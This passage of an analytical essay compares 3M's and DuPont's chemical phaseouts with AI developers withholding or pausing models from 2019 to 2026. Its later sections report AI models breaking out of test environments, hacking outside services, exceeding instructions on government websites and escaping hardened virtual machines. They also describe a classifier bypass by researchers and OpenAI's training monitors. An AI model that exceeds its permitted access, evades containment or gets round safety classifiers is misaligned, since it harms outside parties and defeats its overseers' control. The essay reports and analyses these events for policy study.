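3M's first exit had different results for the two chemicals. The last report to the EPA of a company making or importing PFOS in the United States is from 2002, although companies generally have to report only if they handle at least 25,000 pounds at one site. Many PFOS users could switch to the new alternatives, and no large American producer took 3M's place. The EPA reports do not show whether foreign producers expanded.

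3M's withdrawal from PFOA led its customer DuPont to start making the chemical itself. No rule prevented this, and DuPont had the skill to make PFOA and a profitable product that depended on it. 3M's restraint probably increased the danger for people living near Fayetteville, because it brought PFOA production to their area.

The joint phaseout after 2006 closed much of this gap by including DuPont and its main competitors. But the EPA warns that companies outside the programme may still make, import and use PFOA in the United States. 3M's exit from all PFAS could have a similar limit. BASF plans to leave the business by 2028, according to ChemSec, but other companies will keep making PFAS as long as 3M buys batteries, circuit boards and seals that contain them.

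## Language models held back by OpenAI and Google, 2019 to 2023

After 3M announced that it would stop making PFOA, DuPont took a little over two years to start making its own. Rivals can copy an AI model faster, often within months, so a developer that holds one back has to expect competition soon. OpenAI and Google both held back language models, programs trained to predict the next word of a text, which lets them write prose and answer questions. OpenAI's founders set it up in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory, partly in response to Google's growing influence in AI.

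### GPT-2's staged release

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could continue a passage with a page or more of coherent prose. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) explains that the company would not publish the full model's weights because it feared people would use the model to write misleading news, impersonate others online, and automate spam and abuse. OpenAI instead published a smaller version, about 8 percent of the full size according to MIT Technology Review.

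OpenAI knew other researchers could reproduce its work. It hoped to limit how many did so at first and to give the field time to discuss what such models might do. It called the decision an experiment and admitted it was not sure the decision was right. In May it settled on a "staged release," publishing larger versions one at a time and studying the effects of each. The credibility scores below, out of 10, come from a Cornell University survey of people who read the models' output.

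| Release in 2019 | Parameters | Credibility | What OpenAI reported about other developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | – | Some could reproduce GPT-2 |
| May | 355 million | 6.07 | Many could train a model like this one |
| August | 774 million | 6.72 | More than five groups had replicated GPT-2 |
| November | 1.5 billion | 6.91 | Others had released larger models |

The largest version of GPT-2 wrote text that was only slightly more credible than the previous version's, which made OpenAI more willing to release it. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda. OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse, but conceded that it could not see everything. The lack of a visible disaster during the nine months of staged release is equally consistent with the precaution having worked and with the danger having been exaggerated.

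Other developers also held back large models. Hugging Face, a company that distributes AI models, decided not to release the large GPT-2, and the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI withheld the large versions of a similar system. AI21 Labs, a startup, released only a model the same size as one already available. As late as August 2019, OpenAI knew of no public release of a language model as large as the full GPT-2, although several groups had built one. No law required this restraint, but there was hardly a market for such models yet, so these groups would have earned little by publishing one early.

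OpenAI had no products to sell in 2019, when it delayed releasing the larger versions of GPT-2. The delay is weak evidence that restraint doesn't require a safer substitute, because it barely counts as restraint. OpenAI had planned from early on to publish the larger versions, and it gave its models away, so it lost no sales by waiting and had little profit at stake.

### GPT-3 and paid access

On 11 June 2020 OpenAI opened its next model, GPT-3, to selected customers through an API and kept the weights private. The Next Web's *OpenAI to sell its headline-grabbing text generator as an API* (2020) pointed out that OpenAI had once withheld its text generator for fear of misuse and now wanted to sell it. By September OpenAI had received tens of thousands of applications for access to the API and had licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft for use in Microsoft's own products.

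OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for selling access to the model instead of publishing its weights. Revenue would pay for OpenAI's research, including safety work. The model was so large that few organizations could have run it. And OpenAI could respond more easily to misuse. It reviewed each customer's product before launch, and was most wary of products that let users generate large amounts of text on any subject.

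OpenAI owned a substitute for publishing GPT-3's weights, which was to sell access to the model. Access was enough for most customers, who wanted the text GPT-3 produced. It was worse for researchers who wanted to examine the model and for anyone who wanted to run it privately. Selling access was safer than publishing the weights, but Solaiman (2023) points out in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* that people can still attack a model they can only query.

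Withholding GPT-3's weights was much easier commercially for OpenAI than giving up CFCs was for DuPont, because CFCs earned DuPont money. OpenAI would have earned nothing from the weights by giving them away, as it did with GPT-2's, and any company with enough computers could then have offered the same service for less. Once customers were willing to pay for access, OpenAI therefore had a commercial reason to keep withholding the weights, and no binding rule was needed.

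OpenAI's motives became hard to separate because concern about misuse and concern about revenue were both reasons to keep the weights private, and OpenAI openly gave both. The two concerns should lead to different decisions once rivals publish something equally capable, because withholding then prevents little misuse. OpenAI published GPT-2 at that point but didn't do the same with later models. Meta and DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released models that anyone could download, yet OpenAI released no open model between GPT-2 and August 2025, according to *OpenAI launches its first open model in years* (Goldman, 2025). If misuse had been the only obstacle, OpenAI could have published something no stronger than what was already available. Its caution in 2019, when it had nothing to sell, suggests that its original worry was sincere, but revenue probably better explains why the policy lasted so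 long.

### Open weights again in 2025

DeepSeek's success set off a slump in American technology shares and made OpenAI's position on open models harder to defend. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in a Reddit question-and-answer session early in 2025 that he thought the company had been "on the wrong side of history" on the issue. But in the full remark, which Willison preserved, he added that not everyone at OpenAI agreed and that a new approach was not its highest priority. In March he promised an open model, and OpenAI then missed its planned July release date, according to VentureBeat (2025).

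On 5 August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, which anyone could download and alter for free. The Star's *OpenAI releases free, downloadable models in competition catch-up* (2025) describes them as a challenge to similar American and Chinese models. Fortune's *OpenAI’s open-source pivot shows how U.S. tech is trying to catch up* (2025) quotes Altman as saying he wanted the world to build on American technology based on democratic values.

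OpenAI could afford to give models away because ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users by then and the company kept private its most valuable technology, which customers were still paying to use. It gave up its restraint only where competitors were already offering models for free.

### Google keeps its chatbot private

In January 2020, *Towards a Conversational Agent that Can Chat About…Anything*, by Google researchers Adiwardana and Luong (2020), presented a chatbot called Meena that was meant to discuss any subject. Google, which also held back model weights, declined to offer a public demonstration because of "safety and bias," in a statement quoted by Nichol, the co-founder of a chatbot company.

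Fox Business' *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening* gives the most detailed account of what happened inside Google. Meena's developers wanted at least a limited release like GPT-2's. Gaurav Nemade, a former product manager on the project, said Google's leaders refused because the chatbot did not meet the company's principles on safety and fairness. Google had adopted those principles in 2018, after employees protested its work on a military drone project. Some staff also remembered Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft withdrew in 2016 after users provoked it into supporting Hitler.

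The team renamed its chatbot LaMDA and trained it with more data and computing power. On 18 May 2021 Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, played two recorded conversations at the company's annual conference in which LaMDA answered questions as the dwarf planet Pluto and as a paper airplane. The public could not try it. In *LaMDA*, an announcement published that day, Google warned that such a model could repeat biases, hateful speech or false information, and called minimizing these risks its "highest priority."

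Google had technical grounds for this caution. *LaMDA* (2022) reported that making the model bigger improved its conversation but did less for its safety and factual accuracy. Improving those required separate work, such as screening out unsafe answers and letting the model look up information.

Two of LaMDA's main developers, Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, had pressed for a public demonstration since 2020. Pichai personally asked them to stay but would not promise a release. They left in late 2021 because Google would not release LaMDA, and founded a competitor, Character Technologies, which released a role-playing chatbot in 2022.

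Google considered releasing a version of LaMDA in May 2022, according to Blake Lemoine, an engineer who believed the model was sentient. Lemoine said the company dropped the plan after his claims began to cause controversy inside Google. Google later fired him for violating its employment and data-security policies.

### What a chatbot threatened

Google's search engine was already a profitable way to answer people's questions. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had revenue of nearly $283 billion in 2022, mostly from search advertising. Google also used language models within search, for example to pick out a direct answer to a question, so it could earn money from the technology without letting the public converse with it. Search was a safer substitute for LaMDA on many factual questions because it was less likely to invent an answer, but it couldn't draft a letter or hold a conversation.

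A good chatbot could damage Google's search advertising business. Search engines show a list of links, some of them paid for by advertisers, while a chatbot can give a single answer that leaves users no reason to click. "Google has a business model issue," Amr Awadallah, a former Google employee who now ran a rival startup, told Grant and Metz of the New York Times. Current and former employees also told reporters that executives feared a public demonstration could go wrong and hurt Google's reputation and advertising. So Google, too, had both safety and commercial reasons to hold back a chatbot.

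Google held back its chatbot only while nobody else offered a comparable one. As an invented example, suppose that search earns Google 100, and that its own chatbot would earn 5 but reduce search earnings by 20. Google would earn 85 if it released the chatbot and 100 if it waited, so it waits. If a rival then launches a chatbot that reduces Google's search earnings by the same 20 whatever Google does, Google earns 80 by waiting and 85 by releasing. One competitor can therefore reverse the decision even if the chatbot is exactly as dangerous as before.

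### After ChatGPT

OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. At a staff meeting in December, Google employees asked whether the company had missed its chance. Pichai and Jeff Dean, the head of AI, answered that a company of Google's size had to move "conservatively" because of the "reputational risk," according to The Independent's *Google is not releasing its AI bot competitor to ChatGPT*. *Google SVP Cautions Against Launching AI Products Too Quickly* (Curry, 2022) reported that James Manyika, a Google senior vice-president, spoke publicly that month of the technology's "extraordinary range of risks and challenges."

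Management, already preparing to change course, declared a "code red," and Pichai redirected many groups to work on the threat. Google moved staff from several departments, including Trust and Safety, to help develop and release AI products. In early February Pichai promised investors a public release "very soon" (Bove, 2023, *The A.I. wars heat up as Google makes a major play*).

Google opened Bard, a chatbot based on LaMDA, to outside testers on 6 February 2023, less than ten weeks after ChatGPT's launch. The next day, Microsoft showed a version of its Bing search engine that used OpenAI's technology. A factual error in a promotional video for Bard cost Alphabet $100 billion in market value, according to Thurrott's *Google’s Bard AI Launches in Early Access Today*. Google still began admitting the public in the United States and Britain from a waiting list on 21 March.

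Hsiao and Collins (2023) admitted in the launch announcement, *Try Bard and share your feedback*, that Bard could present false information confidently, and gave the example of a houseplant whose scientific name Bard had got wrong. They called Bard "complementary" to Google Search. In April, Bloomberg reported complaints from Google employees that the company had rushed Bard out despite obvious ethical problems (summarized in SiliconANGLE's *Google employees say Bard AI was pushed out despite ethical flaws*, 2023).

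Google said that it often reassesses when to release products, and that with so much excitement it wanted testers to have Bard even if it wasn't perfect. It took some precautions, running Bard on a smaller version of LaMDA, starting with a limited group and capping the length of conversations. It also said it had made LaMDA safer and more accurate over the years. But the competition had changed far more than the model since December. Google could have released a small, limited version in 2021, and its developers had asked for one.

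### Comparing the two firms

OpenAI kept GPT-3's weights private but sold access to the model, while Google withheld even access to LaMDA. OpenAI's restraint was easier to keep up because it gave up almost no customers. When Google announced Bard, it also planned to offer developers access to LaMDA through an API, as OpenAI had done with GPT-3 since 2020.

The cases are also linked through ChatGPT. OpenAI ran ChatGPT on its own servers, so it could keep the weights private and still offer the product to millions of people. ChatGPT also led Google to end its own restraint.

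Google's conduct is evidence against the claim that owning a safer substitute is enough to make a firm's restraint last. Google owned search, one of the most profitable products in the world, and still released its chatbot within four months of a rival's. The strength of this evidence depends on how well search qualifies as a substitute. Google's aim also differed from DuPont's in an important way, because DuPont wanted to move customers to its safer product, while Google wanted to keep people using the one they already had.

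OpenAI's case fits the weaker claim that owning a substitute helps a firm show restraint, but it doesn't show how much. The API gave OpenAI a reason to keep its weights private, yet large companies often kept theirs private without selling access. Solaiman lists Google's image generator Imagen and DeepMind's language model Gopher among systems that outsiders could not use. Google may have been protecting its search business, its reputation or its research lead. Isolating the effect of paid access would require a developer that lost its API business and still had to decide whether to publish its weights.

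Google had no protection like that which the ozone treaty gave DuPont, because no rule kept OpenAI or anyone else from launching a chatbot while Google waited. Once ChatGPT was available, Google had more to lose by waiting because of its search business.

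## Pauses at Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026

Google broke no public commitment by launching Bard, because it had never promised to hold back its chatbot. Anthropic, an AI developer founded by former OpenAI employees, did commit to restraint in its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, which required it to pause or delay training more advanced models if their abilities outgrew its safety controls. Anthropic removed that requirement in February 2026, but later that year both Anthropic and OpenAI halted some of their most advanced work for weeks at a time.

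### The promise of 2023

The policy consisted of if-then commitments, as Anthropic (2026) explains in the post announcing the policy's third version. If a model passed a set level of capability, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic had to introduce stricter safeguards against misuse and against theft of the model's weights. The company called each set of safeguards an AI Safety Level (ASL). It defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, because it didn't yet know what safeguards such capable models would require.

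This structure created the duty to pause, because if a model had reached the next level and the safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic could comply only by waiting. The company expected that some of the later safeguards would be difficult or impossible to build alone. It hoped that by then competitors would have adopted similar policies and governments would be ready to help.

Some of this happened. Within a few months, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted frameworks broadly similar to Anthropic's, and California, New York and the European Union later began to require developers to publish such plans. In May 2025 Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards for some of its models. This mostly meant adding classifiers, which are programs that check users' requests and the model's answers for dangerous material on chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic did this without outside help and at what it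 considers a reasonable cost. The policy changed how the company sold its models, but Anthropic's post mentions no model that it had to stop training.

### What version 3.0 changed

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, dated 24 February 2026, contains two lists. The first sets out the measures Anthropic plans to take regardless of what its competitors do. The second recommends safeguards for each level of capability, which Anthropic believes would manage the risks adequately if the whole industry adopted them. Anthropic also committed to publishing a roadmap of nonbinding safety goals and, every three to six months, a report on its models' risks. Firstpost reported that the new version dropped the clause requiring a pause.

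Anthropic's first reason was that its thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that they posed little risk, but the tests could not show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial did not settle the matter, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Anthropic applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution, but it could hardly persuade other companies to do the same with evidence it found inconclusive itself.

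Governments had also moved slowly, and the political mood had shifted towards competitiveness and economic growth. Finally, the safeguards for the highest levels might be impossible without collective action. Anthropic cites a report by the research institute RAND, which found that security good enough to stop the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

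This last reason is incomplete. An if-then promise already requires the company to stop if the safeguards are out of reach. Difficult safeguards make a long pause more likely, but that is a reason to drop the promise only if a long pause by Anthropic alone would be worse than continuing without the safeguards.

The February post doesn't argue that competitors would carry on if Anthropic stopped. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, came closer to that argument in the autumn, when he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that not building AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers. A purely commercial argument also supports dropping the promise, because during a long pause Anthropic would have had only its older models to sell, and no rule would have stopped its competitors from releasing better ones. Both arguments predict the revision, so the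 revision alone can't show which one mattered more.

Firstpost described the change as weakening a cornerstone safety pledge and wrote that the guardrails appeared to be coming off. Anthropic's post addresses part of this criticism. The company says it could have technically kept the promise by defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 so loosely that any model would comply, but rejected this because it would have undermined the spirit of the policy. It also says it always intended the policy to change over time.

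That is a reasonable defence against a charge of dishonesty, but a weaker one against the charge that the promise was worth little, because Anthropic withdrew it before reaching the levels where keeping it might have been expensive. Anthropic also lists an "anti-regulatory political climate" among its reasons for revising the policy. DuPont similarly dropped its research on CFC substitutes when the threat of regulation faded.

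### OpenAI's halts

Five months after Anthropic's revision, both companies' models began causing trouble outside the laboratory. The main halts that followed were these:

| Announced in 2026 | Company | What it held up | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models | Two weeks, with the largest planned run still on hold |
| 1 September | Anthropic | Higher-risk reinforcement learning on unreleased models | Several weeks |
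| Late September | OpenAI | Training of its most advanced models | About four weeks |
| 28 September | OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | A successor was out by mid-November |
| 30 November | Anthropic | Training of its next model | At least six weeks |

Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and error, rewarding it for success, so it can teach the model to cheat or do damage if that earns the reward. In July, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked into the AI company Hugging Face and four other services, according to Fortune (2026). Redwood Research, which OpenAI brought in to examine the breach, concluded that the models were trying to get a good score and were not pursuing a longer-term plan.

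OpenAI separately found early evidence that Astra, an unreleased model, might have "critical" hacking ability. OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, required the company to slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). This if-then promise worked as intended, at least for a while.

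*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how OpenAI isolated risky training from the internet and began monitoring far more of it. Detectors examine the model's internal activity at every step, and more powerful automated systems investigate anything suspicious. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is a false alarm, they should pause the activity. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the work it monitors. The company reported "great cost and delays" to its research, although Fortune noted that work on products for customers continued.

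OpenAI designed the new controls so that a single failure would not give a model unauthorized access to the internet. In September, however, one of its research models used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI halted training of its most capable models, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

OpenAI disclosed other bad news only hours before announcing the halt (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). Over the summer, its agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) had gone beyond their instructions while searching government websites. In one case, they found public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere on the internet.

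OpenAI promised to resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards." Outsiders could not check this condition, because OpenAI set no test and would judge its own confidence. The company also expected to have to pause again.

OpenAI announced on 23 October that training had resumed. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reported that OpenAI had also resumed internal use of its most advanced systems and had barred internet access during frontier training. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* says that the company tested the new arrangement by having its strongest models attack it. The models found ways to escape from hardened virtual machines (simulated computers meant to contain them), to reach the internet and to communicate between isolated tasks. OpenAI therefore used the four-week pause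 to test its security, but the test also showed how hard these models are to contain.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September, with training still on hold, OpenAI also delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). OpenAI had to weigh the model's greater persistence at finishing tasks against its unauthorized behaviour. Gizchina's *OpenAI Drops GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Plans Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reported that OpenAI had dropped the October release altogether.

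Whether OpenAI delayed or cancelled GPT-6.1 makes little difference, because a replacement came soon. The research group Epoch AI published test results for GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, so customers waited less than seven weeks for a newer model even if GPT-6.1 would have come out on 1 October.

It is also unclear how much of this was restraint as defined here, which requires holding back a product that the firm could profitably sell. A business that uses an AI agent to organize its files does not want one that breaks into other systems to finish the job. OpenAI would have had trouble selling such a model to careful customers and might have had to pay for the damage. DuPont likewise dropped CFC substitutes that failed toxicity tests while still trying to sell a refrigerant.

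### Anthropic's pauses

Anthropic paused some security tests and the riskier kinds of reinforcement learning in the summer, after incidents in which its own models took unauthorized actions. In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 continued to treat its environment as a simulation after encountering evidence that it was connected to the real internet, according to *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026). Most of Anthropic's reinforcement learning had resumed by 1 September, according to *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Axios, 2026).

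Anthropic announced a delay on 30 November, and Amodei said no incident had prompted it. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company pushed back training of its next-generation model by at least six weeks. It wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how well the model follows its users' intentions and human values. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) instead describes the six weeks as a delay to a model's public release.

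The confusion is understandable because Anthropic was delaying or restricting several things at once. In a passage that Johnson quotes, Amodei wrote that the company had also paused the general release of new frontier models until it improved the classifiers that detect misuse. It had limited its own employees' use of another model while it strengthened monitoring. Anthropic's condition for ending the training delay was as subjective as OpenAI's, since it could extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January."

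The six-week delay was only part of what Anthropic gave up. It had already moved dozens of technical staff from building models to safety and security work, and it was moving more than 100 others, including senior leaders. These transfers have no announced end and may set the company back more than the delay, because the staff would otherwise have been improving its products.

Amodei also wants a law that would make every developer wait before using a much more powerful model to build the next one, and he suggests 60 to 90 days. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait on its own. The difference suggests how much delay the company will accept while competitors remain free to continue. DuPont likewise wanted a global limit on CFCs years before it promised to give them up.

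### Why they paused without a rule

No American law required any of these halts, and after OpenAI's in September, President Donald Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes." But companies could reasonably expect regulation later. Johnson notes that voters' anger about AI had helped define the November elections, and that the Democratic leader in the House had promised to make AI regulation a priority. A firm that expects rules soon may restrain itself to influence them, as DuPont did in 1986.

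Pressure from employees was more immediate. More than 1,100 people at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed an open letter asking the US government to help build a way of slowing frontier development if necessary. Several senior safety staff had recently left OpenAI. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, argued that more researchers would have left if the company had not paused, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

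The harm from PFOA became public too late to hurt the managers responsible. AI researchers, however, can see a dangerous decision as it happens and leave for a competitor, so restraint helps an AI company's reputation more, and sooner, than it helped a chemical company's.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes using this pressure on purpose. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks the recruit to tell the companies that lost out. He writes that those companies then almost always become more interested in the practice. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) likes the idea but worries that recruits may praise a practice just to fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead the other companies. His larger objection is that a leading company that races in order to set a good example also makes everyone else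 race, and he considers Anthropic's example far from good enough.

Other critics have doubted the motive for slowing down. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Amodei was calling for a slower industry while Anthropic was ahead of its competitors, making a profit and preparing to go public. A limit on every company's pace could preserve Anthropic's lead, much as a product standard can help a dominant firm in Salop and Scheffman's model. But Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX, who had no such lead to protect, also responded favourably to the proposal. The November delay is harder to explain this way too, because a leader that slows down alone gives its competitors time to catch up.

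Amodei writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. Mowshowitz thinks the company sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing, sometimes does not, and sometimes has little choice because of outside pressure.

### Is an older model an owned substitute?

Both companies kept selling their released models during the pauses. These models did much of the same work as the delayed ones and earned money for the same firm, so they meet two parts of the definition of an owned substitute. They were probably also safer, because older models have weaker hacking skills and their developers have had longer to study them and add safeguards. But the difference in safety is a matter of degree, since the incidents in July involved models that the companies had already trained.

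The larger difference from DuPont is that an older AI model loses value quickly. DuPont expected its CFC substitutes to earn more each year as the treaty removed the competition, whereas an AI company that pauses alone expects its existing models to earn less each year because its competitors keep improving theirs.

In an invented example, a company's existing model earns 100 a week and a new one would earn 120. While the company delays the new model, the existing model's weekly earnings fall by 2 each week as customers move to competitors. A six-week delay costs the company 150, about a fifth of what the new model would have earned. After a year, the existing model earns nothing, and the company is in the same position as a firm with no substitute.

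If competitors had to wait too, the existing model would keep its customers, and each week of delay would cost only 20. The six-week pause would then cost 120 instead of 150, and a year-long pause would cost 1,040 instead of about 3,700. A binding rule therefore matters much more for a long pause than for a short one. This may be why both companies paused for weeks on their own but asked for government help with anything longer.

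Sales of an older model can therefore pay for a delay but not for giving up a capability permanently. Anthropic came closer to DuPont's position when it restricted Claude Mythos, because it could sell a more tightly guarded model of the same class.

### The rise in Anthropic's shares

Anthropic's shares, which had begun trading on the Nasdaq in November, rose roughly 7 percent when the market opened on the day of the announcement. Fortune linked the rise to the announcement in its headline. If investors did reward the delay, a firm might gain financially from restraint even if it has no safer substitute to sell.

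The delay itself is too short to explain such a large change. If it pushed back all of Anthropic's future profits by six weeks, the company would be worth only about 1 percent less, at a discount rate of 10 percent a year. Investors who ignored safety entirely should therefore have barely reacted. A 7 percent rise means that investors either took the delay as a sign of something more important or were responding to other news.

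Investors also had other news to react to, including rumours over the weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in using AI to defeat encryption. The company had not confirmed the rumours, and some experts dismissed some of the claims as exaggerated. But investors who believed them might have concluded that Anthropic's technology was more advanced than anyone had thought. The delay could have strengthened that impression, since a company has more reason to hold back a very powerful model than a mediocre one. In that case, investors would have been paying for the dangerous capability rather than the restraint.

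Investors may also have thought that better security would reduce the risk of lawsuits, theft or harsh regulation. A newly listed company's share price can also move sharply for no clear reason, and a jump at the opening may not last the day. Like the rise in 3M's shares in 2000, this jump is poor evidence that investors reward restraint.

### Delays and lasting restraint

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic postponed work that they meant to continue, whereas DuPont stopped making CFCs permanently. Amodei was explicit about this in November, when he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable." The pauses show that AI companies will accept a delay of several weeks without a binding rule or a new product to sell. They are not evidence that a company would permanently give up a profitable capability under the same conditions.

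Anthropic's original policy is the closest evidence on that question, because it set no limit on how long a pause might last. The promise to pause lasted 29 months, until Anthropic removed it when the higher levels began to look unattainable. This weakly supports the claim that a firm must own a substitute for its restraint to last. The support is weak because Anthropic lacked a binding rule on its competitors as well as a substitute, and because it never had to choose between stopping and breaking its word.

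Amodei has since made a looser promise. He believes it is possible to build AI safely, and writes that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop." Like DuPont's promise of 1975, this sets no threshold and leaves the company to judge the evidence. Anthropic's decision in January will be a small test of how it does so. The test will be harder if a competitor has released a better model by then, because Anthropic's older models will already be losing customers.

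## Claude Mythos restricted, Claude Fable sold

On 7 April 2026, seven months before its November delay, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that was unusually good at breaking into software. It gave access only to selected organizations and did not plan to put the model on general sale. On 9 June it began selling the public Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with safeguards. This is the AI case most like DuPont's, because the same firm limited a dangerous product and earned money from a safer one.

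### The April restriction

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw, in an operating system known for its security, was 27 years old and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Anthropic expected other developers to have equally capable models before long, and it wanted defenders to fix as many flaws as possible first.

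Anthropic gave the model to 11 partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organizations that maintain important software. The first $100 million of use was free. After that, participants would pay $25 for each million tokens (words or parts of words) they sent to the model and $125 for each million it wrote. So it planned to earn something even from the restricted model, though only from a few customers.

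In early June, CyberScoop reported that Anthropic would not release models of this class to the public because it lacked safeguards that could prevent serious misuse. Days later, Anthropic released one, Claude Fable. The release was consistent with the April announcement, which had said that Anthropic eventually wanted to sell such models widely, once it could block their most dangerous outputs. Dianne Na Penn, a product head at Anthropic, told Fortune (2026) that the company released Fable because it had become more confident in its safeguards. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to hurry, since it had filed confidentially to go public the week before, according to AIxploria's *Claude Fable 5*.

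### How far ahead Mythos was

Some critics thought Anthropic was exaggerating. *Against credulous AI hype*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that readers should treat such announcements as advertising to customers and investors. A company that calls its product too dangerous to sell is also telling people how powerful the product is.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) gathered the public evidence in June. It separates finding a flaw from writing an exploit (a way to use the flaw to crash a program or take control of it), because an attacker needs both skills. To measure exploit writing, Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two to three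 months ahead.

The evidence on finding flaws is less clear. At 21 organizations, the number of serious flaws on record was 142 percent above the 2025 baseline in April and 262 percent above it in May. But Anthropic was paying for a lot of searching, and older models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget. The maintainers of curl, which is heavily audited software, had already used other AI scanners. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl and raised four false alarms.

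If the trend continued, leading models would reach Mythos Preview's level at writing exploits around November 2026. A restriction by one firm could therefore give defenders only months. The delay helps only if they use it to fix software flaws, and Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* describes checking, disclosing and patching them as the new bottleneck.

### What Fable withholds

Anthropic released Fable 5 together with Claude Mythos 5, a successor to Mythos Preview that it again limited to selected organizations. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. In Fable, classifiers check each exchange for three subjects: hacking, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using a model's answers to train a competing one). If a classifier detects one of these, Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker model, answers instead, and the user gets a notice.

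Users get the full model for everything else, such as ordinary programming, financial analysis or reading charts. Anthropic reported that more than 95 percent of sessions involved no diversion. In its tests, Fable made no progress on offensive hacking tasks, though nobody in those tests tried to evade the safeguards.

The classifiers also deliberately block many harmless requests, so that a user who slightly tricks a classifier will usually reach only something harmless. At launch they blocked almost all biology requests. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), waiting for more precise classifiers would have delayed the general release by weeks or months. In August an update cut the number of biology requests diverted to a weaker model by about 85 percent, but professional biology research was still diverted.

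Security professionals lost a useful tool. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains them, told CSO that Fable had passed his routine defensive work, including incident response and basic forensics, to Opus 4.8. Business customers also had to let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days so that it could look for misuse, a requirement the company admitted had "real costs for us with customers."

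### The order of 12 June

Three days after Fable went on sale, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop any foreign national from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The company had no quick way to check nationality, so it cut off all customers, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The law firm Greenberg Traurig called the order the first known American use of export controls of this kind.

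Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards and gotten the model to identify several software flaws and show how an attacker could exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models, including GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws, and that every model Anthropic tested could produce the same exploit. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but if the result is right, the government withdrew Fable over capabilities that customers could get from other models.

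Anthropic trained another classifier, which blocks the Amazon technique more than 99 percent of the time but also interrupts harmless programming more often. On 26 June the government let some American organizations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day, 19 days after the order. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) described the result as a fragile truce.

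The order stopped Anthropic's products but left its rivals' on sale, so it was not a binding rule in the sense used here. DuPont was in a similar position after the American aerosol ban of 1978, which did not bind its European competitors. Both companies then wanted a rule that covered everyone. Anthropic asked for strong regulation "applied equally across frontier model developers."

### What the safer version earns

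Anthropic charges the same for the guarded and the restricted versions:

| 2026 | Model | Who can buy it | Price per million tokens, input and output |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Mythos Preview | Selected organizations | $25 and $125, after free credits |
| June | Mythos 5 | Selected organizations | $10 and $50 |
| June | Fable 5 | Anyone | $10 and $50 |
| November | Mythos 5.2 | Vetted organizations | $8 and $40 |
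| November | Fable 5.2 | Anyone | $8 and $40 |

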